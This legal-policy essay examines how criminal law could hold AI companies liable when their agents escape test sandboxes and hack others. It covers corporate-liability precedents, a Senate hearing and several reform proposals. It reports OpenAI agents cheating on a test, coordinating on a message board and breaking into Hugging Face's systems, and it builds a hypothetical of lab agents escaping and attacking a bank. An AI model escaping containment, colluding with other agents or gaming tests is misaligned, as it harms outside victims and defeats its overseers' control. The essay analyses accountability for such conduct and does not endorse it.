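American law makes it fairly easy to convict a company once the prosecutor has found a guilty employee. The employee can be quite junior, and the company can be convicted even if the employee disobeyed it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. His managers had twice told him to stay out of the boycott. The Ninth Circuit still upheld Hilton's conviction under competition law.

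English law traditionally looked for a "directing mind" near the top of the company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised discounted washing powder, ran out of it, and charged a customer the full price after the shop's manager failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords quashed Tesco's conviction because it regarded the manager as a separate person from the company, and the company had taken reasonable care to supervise him.

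In 2023 Parliament adopted a broader rule for economic crimes, under which a company is guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the business. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, treats this as the general English test today. The head of a laboratory's security department would probably qualify as a senior manager, but an engineer responding to alerts overnight would not.

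Neither country's rule helps a prosecutor if no employee committed a crime. An AI agent is not an employee, let alone a senior manager.

### Knowledge spread over many employees

One team at OpenAI saw the agents' message board in May and on-call staff recognised it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage reportedly did not know about it. A prosecutor would want to combine what these different people knew.

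*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) gives some support for attributing employees' combined knowledge to their company. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, even if no single employee understood the whole. The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up their work and should not escape liability because this also divides up their knowledge. Other courts have been more sceptical. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the government prove guilty knowledge in a civil fraud case by adding together what several innocent employees knew.

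Even on the First Circuit's approach, pooling employees' knowledge would establish only that OpenAI knew its agents had defeated the server and were working together. That would help to prove that the company knew of a risk, but not that it intended to enter Hugging Face's computers, because combining what employees knew cannot create a purpose that none of them had. In the bank's case, the prosecution had to prove wilfulness separately, and the jury could infer it from the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties.

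### The engineer, the manager and the chief executive

Suppose a laboratory sets 5,000 agents to work on hacking exercises with their safeguards off. In March a few of them reach the internet through the package server but do no damage. The engineer who built the test closes the hole and recommends a second barrier, which would take two weeks. Her manager reads the recommendation, decides that the delay is too long and restarts the test. The chief executive sees one line about the episode in a monthly summary. In April agents escape through a different hole, enter a bank's network with stolen passwords and freeze its payments for two days. The bank loses $4 million. Nobody is hurt, and nobody at the laboratory knows about the attack until it is over.

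The engineer is unlikely to be held responsible. She may have built a poor sandbox, but she spotted the weakness and reported it. Her recommendation is also the best evidence against her manager.

The manager was probably reckless, because he knew that agents had already got out and that an expert wanted a second barrier, and he went ahead anyway to save two weeks. That does not make him guilty of hacking the bank under current American law, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access and he did not intentionally access the bank's systems.

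The chief executive was further from the decision, but she had the power to change it. American law has a doctrine for people in her position, which comes from two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers, relabelled them and shipped them. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although he had no personal part in the shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The statute required no awareness of wrongdoing and applied to anyone with a "responsible share" in the transaction. The majority admitted that this could be harsh on a blameless manager, but preferred to place the risk on people who could at least find out about the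 danger than on the public.

*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the following year, and wrote to Park. When he asked his staff about the problem, they assured him that a vice-president was dealing with it. The inspectors returned to Baltimore and found that conditions were better, but there were still rats. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An officer can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation, and the prosecution must then prove that he was not.

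Park's case looks much like the chief executive's. Park relied on subordinates whose system had already failed once, in Philadelphia, and the Court thought that failure had warned him he could not safely rely on them.

But the doctrine has limits that would protect her. It applies to statutes that regulate dangers to the public without requiring a guilty mind, and the CFAA is not one of them. Most of these offences are also minor. In 2016 the Eighth Circuit upheld three-month prison sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. The three judges disagreed over how much fault a prison term requires, and one would have set the sentences aside. For now, *Park* is mainly a model that legislators could copy, but it would become very important to executives at AI companies if Congress made it a regulatory offence to let a hacking agent escape.

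### The Senate hearing

On 30 September 2026 a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Hawley described his aim in two ways. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes him as saying, "if you break it, you pay for it", which is close to strict liability. Roll Call quotes him as blaming companies that crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank by making a product "in a reckless kind of way". The laboratory in the bank case would have to pay under either version, but one that had taken every reasonable precaution would have to pay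 only under the first.

Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, told the senators that victims and regulators can already use negligence, product liability and the rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. He argued that criminal law is harder to use because legislatures wrote its intent requirements for human offenders. He wanted Congress to consider strict liability when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He told Liu that without new legislation there would be "a lot of confusing case law".

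LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested amending the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack. Victims can already do so if they prove intent, so his suggestion would matter most if it relaxed that requirement. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

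These ideas concern who pays. Three other proposals would let a prosecutor convict a company although nobody there wanted an intrusion.

### Counting the AI's conduct as the company's

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, would keep the existing crimes but broaden what counts as a company's conduct. He thinks the assumption that a company acts only through human beings is outdated. In his view, if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as it treats an employee's. *Law-Following AI* (2025) starts from a similar observation, that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them, but focuses on designing agents to obey the law.

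The prosecutor in the bank case would have to prove that the laboratory controlled the agents and benefited from them, and that what the agents did meets the definition of a crime. Entering the bank's systems with stolen passwords and freezing its payments would easily satisfy the physical part of the CFAA offence. Diamantis would let a court infer the mental part, a guilty state of mind, from a pattern of harmful conduct. The agents' long search for a way into the bank after the escape in March might be enough of a pattern.

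The laboratory could argue that it had lost control of the agents by the time they reached the bank. It could also deny that it benefited. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, which spoils the measurement the company was paying for, and an employee who cheats in his own appraisal isn't serving his employer. A court might answer that the laboratory benefits from running the agents in general and could have stopped them at any time. But a laboratory could raise both of its arguments in exactly the cases that the proposal is meant to cover.

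Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer, calls the idea "an elegant repair" but has three objections. It ignores the quality of the company's safeguards, since the company is guilty of whatever the agent did. A pattern of conduct may be difficult and expensive to prove. And the prosecutor still has to fit an AI system's behaviour into the definition of a crime that legislators wrote for people. The first objection is the most serious, because a laboratory that built three barriers and monitored its agents around the clock would be as guilty as one that built none.

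### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe would create a new offence instead, modelled on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Britain already had similar offences of failing to prevent bribery and tax evasion. Section 199 could not cover the bank case, because it covers only fraud and an AI agent is not a person.

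For Slabe's offence, the prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a company could be convicted over a model it had never released. The prosecutor would not have to prove what the system or anyone at the company knew or intended. In what Slabe describes as a "trial of the safeguards", the company would then avoid conviction if it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

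A legislature would still have to set the threshold of harm. If it counted only deaths and injuries, the offence would not cover the bank case. If it counted any loss above $5,000, a prosecutor could charge a company when the only loss was a forensic specialist's fee for a morning's work. The legislature would also need to consider the words "developed and deployed", which exclude a business that runs a model developed by another company. That exclusion may be sensible for a bakery whose coding agent breaks into a supplier's database, but not for a large company that removes a bought model's safeguards and runs thousands of agents.

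Slabe argues that the offence would not be alien to American law, since *Dotterweich* and *Park* distinguished the person who did the act from the person at fault for not preventing it. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, an offence to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024. That offence helps support punishing a failure of compliance, but it requires the government to prove wilfulness, which Slabe's would not.

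### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the same day that they had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they planned to. By early December there was no public report of a vote.

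The bill would amend the CFAA and create both civil and criminal liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

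Roll Call describes the tests differently, as "reckless design" for companies that build agents and "reckless deployment" for those that use them. Its version makes more sense for operators, because the wording that 葉 reports, taken literally, attributes the recklessness to the agent. An agent has no legally recognised state of mind, so a court would probably have to read that wording as referring to the person who deployed the agent.

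The difference between "knew or should have known" and "reckless design" matters more for developers. Every laboratory with a capable coding model knows that the model can hack, so the words "knew or should have known" would rarely protect anyone. The case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence claim. A statute with that test would make ordinary carelessness in computer security a federal crime, and Congress has hardly ever criminalized ordinary carelessness outside pollution law. "Reckless design" would instead require proof that somebody consciously disregarded the risk.

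According to 葉, the bill would also let state attorneys general enforce it, along with the federal attorney general. This could be its most important provision, because several states have already investigated or sued OpenAI while federal prosecutors have charged nobody. Murphy has also said that executives could face prison if their products cause harm. That would require the statute to define "operator" or "developer" to include individuals, or a prosecutor to show that the executive was personally at fault.

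### The bank case under each set of rules

The laboratory built and ran the agents, so it would be both a developer and an operator under the Hawley–Murphy bill. Its manager had read the engineer's recommendation, which is good evidence of recklessness. If he had not opened it, recklessness would be much harder to prove, but a "should have known" test would still cover the company, and so would Slabe's offence.

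| | What the prosecutor must prove | The laboratory whose sandbox had leaked | A laboratory that took every reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law (CFAA) | A person intentionally accessed the bank's computers without authorisation | Not guilty; nor are the engineer, manager or chief executive | Not guilty |
| Diamantis | The laboratory controlled and benefited from the agents, and their conduct amounts to a crime, with intent inferred from a pattern | Probably guilty of hacking, if the court accepts the pattern; no individual is guilty | Possibly guilty too, because precautions don't count |
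| Slabe | The system caused harm above the threshold, and the laboratory developed and deployed it | Guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions, which the ignored recommendation makes very difficult; no individual is guilty | Not guilty, if it can prove its precautions |
| Hawley–Murphy, as 葉 reports it | For a developer, that it should have known of the hacking ability and lacked reasonable safeguards | Probably guilty; individuals only if the definitions include them | Not guilty |
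| Hawley–Murphy, as Roll Call reports it | Reckless design or reckless deployment | Probably guilty, because the manager knew of the risk; he may be guilty himself | Not guilty |

Present law acquits the laboratory that ignored its engineer's warning as readily as the careful one, which is the best argument for changing it. Diamantis's proposal has the opposite fault, because it may convict both.

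### Punishing a company that nobody made guilty

Some scholars think companies should never face criminal punishment. In 1991 Albert Alschuler, a law professor, compared punishing them to the deodand, an old English practice of forfeiting an animal or object, such as a cart, that had killed somebody. Punishment had no effect on the cart, and he thought blaming a corporation made little more sense. The punishment falls on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. After a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, the firm collapsed and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005.

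V. S. Khanna made a more practical case in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1996. He argued that civil liability can usually deter companies as well as criminal liability can, and that it costs less and doesn't carry the special protections the law gives people accused of crimes.

Slabe answers that a conviction, unlike an award of damages, condemns what the company did. It also lets a court withdraw a model from use or put the company on probation with a supervised compliance programme. A civil court can also order a company to change its practices, and California is asking for such an order against OpenAI, which weakens the point about remedies. Slabe also observes that Hugging Face had commercial reasons not to sue, but an attorney general can bring a civil case without the victim's help.

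That leaves condemnation, which is worthwhile only if the company deserves it. Slabe therefore rejects strict criminal liability and gives the company a defence. A laboratory that ignored its own engineer's warning deserves some blame even if nobody would consider the decision a crime. People who oppose all punishment for negligence would still object.

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department cybersecurity official, told Johnson that amending the CFAA might not help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. An offence that covers only AI agents could miss a conventional program like the Morris worm. But a neutral offence of recklessly causing unauthorised access would reach well beyond AI laboratories. It could cover a student who carelessly points a scanning tool at the wrong address, and Bailey helped to steer the department away from prosecuting well-meaning security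 researchers. Congress could avoid much of this overreach by limiting the offence to cases of serious harm, which a misdirected scan seldom causes.

### Making the company prove its innocence

Slabe's offence requires jurors to convict if they think it exactly as likely as not that the laboratory's precautions were reasonable, whereas they would have to acquit if the prosecutor had to disprove reasonable precautions beyond reasonable doubt. This difference matters a lot because experts disagree about what a reasonable sandbox looks like.

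Slabe replies that the company holds the evidence. Only the laboratory knows who read the alerts and what was said at the restart meeting, and an outsider would need months to reconstruct those facts. English law already takes this approach to workplace safety. An employer charged under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, and in *R v Davies* (2002) the Court of Appeal held that this burden was compatible with the right to a fair trial.

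An American court might be less willing to accept the proposal. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed New York to make a man accused of murder prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, so legislatures can place the burden of proving some defences on the accused. But the Court also warned that there are limits on turning the elements of a crime into defences. Slabe concedes that the proposal is in substance a negligence offence with the burden reversed. A defence lawyer would quote this concession, because if negligence is what makes the company guilty, the Constitution arguably requires the government to prove it.

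A compromise would require the company to produce evidence of its precautions but leave the prosecutor to prove that they were unreasonable. *Park* treats an officer's claim of powerlessness in much the same way. Prosecutors would get the records they need, and the company would keep the benefit of the doubt.

### The effect on disclosure

Anthropic discovered three intrusions only because it reviewed its test records after OpenAI's announcement. A company that expects prosecution may not look as hard. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that the public may never hear about many incidents. Slabe cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report even the Hugging Face attack.

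The prosecution of Skansen Interiors, a small London refurbishment company, gives this objection some support. When its new management discovered in 2014 that the company had paid bribes to win contracts, they reported it to the police. Prosecutors still charged Skansen with failing to prevent bribery. A jury convicted it in 2018 because the company could not prove that it had adequate procedures, although by then it had no assets and the judge imposed no punishment. A lawyer would mention this case before advising an AI company to publish anything.

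Congress could require companies to report escapes, so that staying silent is riskier than reporting. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte have introduced, would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Slabe. The Justice Department already has a policy of generally not prosecuting companies that promptly report their own wrongdoing, cooperate and repair the damage, and Congress could write a similar rule into the statute creating a new offence. Searching for past escapes would also help a company prove due diligence.

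These measures would work better for an incident that somebody is bound to discover than for one that leaves no trace outside the laboratory. If only the company knows about an escape, enforcing a reporting duty depends on employees coming forward, so any new offence would need to be accompanied by protection for whistleblowers.

### Slowing useful work

Republicans on the subcommittee mostly worried about competition with China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst of Iowa. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought policymakers were caught between the two dangers. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet and social media, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

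The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises. The day before the hearing, AI executives at the White House signed a commitment to safety controls and audits, which Trump called "morally binding". A separate 2025 bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much stricter, and would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment (Reason, 2025). A criminal offence interferes less with ordinary work than such a licence, because it applies only once harm has occurred.

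In the bank case, the second barrier would have delayed the laboratory's test by two weeks, which could not plausibly decide the race with China. Legal uncertainty is a more serious problem. If nobody knows which precautions a jury will consider reasonable, a nervous company may cancel tests that would have made its models safer, and a small one may not be able to afford legal advice. Britain faced the same difficulty with its fraud offence, and the government published guidance on reasonable procedures before the offence took effect. Guidance on containment would go out of date faster than guidance on fraud, but even a short list of precautions, such as testing whether the sandbox is sealed and stopping a run after an unexplained alert, would give companies something to rely on.

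Slabe also cites AI's broad benefits as a reason to allow a defence of reasonable precautions. Strict liability suits the transport of nuclear waste, because society loses little if companies do less of it. It suits AI less well, because punishing careful laboratories would discourage work that people want.

### Models that the developer no longer controls

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its internal parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Users can then remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot stop a run or recall the model. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to weaken both.

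Suppose a developer publishes a model with good safeguards, and a year later a stranger removes them, gives the model hacking tasks and lets it attack a hospital. Diamantis's test would probably clear the developer, because it no longer controlled the agent. Slabe's offence might still apply, because the developer built the model and released it publicly. The developer would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable, and the prosecutor would ask why it published a model whose safeguards anybody could remove. The "reasonable safeguards" test that 葉 reports raises the same difficulty. If a safeguard counts as reasonable only when a determined user cannot remove it, publishing a model that can hack becomes a crime in practice, even though no legislature has voted to ban it.

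It would be fairer to judge the developer by what it knew and had done by the day of release, including whether it had tested how easily users could remove the safeguards. Whoever runs the model afterwards would be responsible for containing it. That person may be hard to find or have no money, so victims would sometimes get no compensation. This difficulty does not arise when a laboratory's agents escape from its own test, because the laboratory still has the model and the machines and can switch them off.
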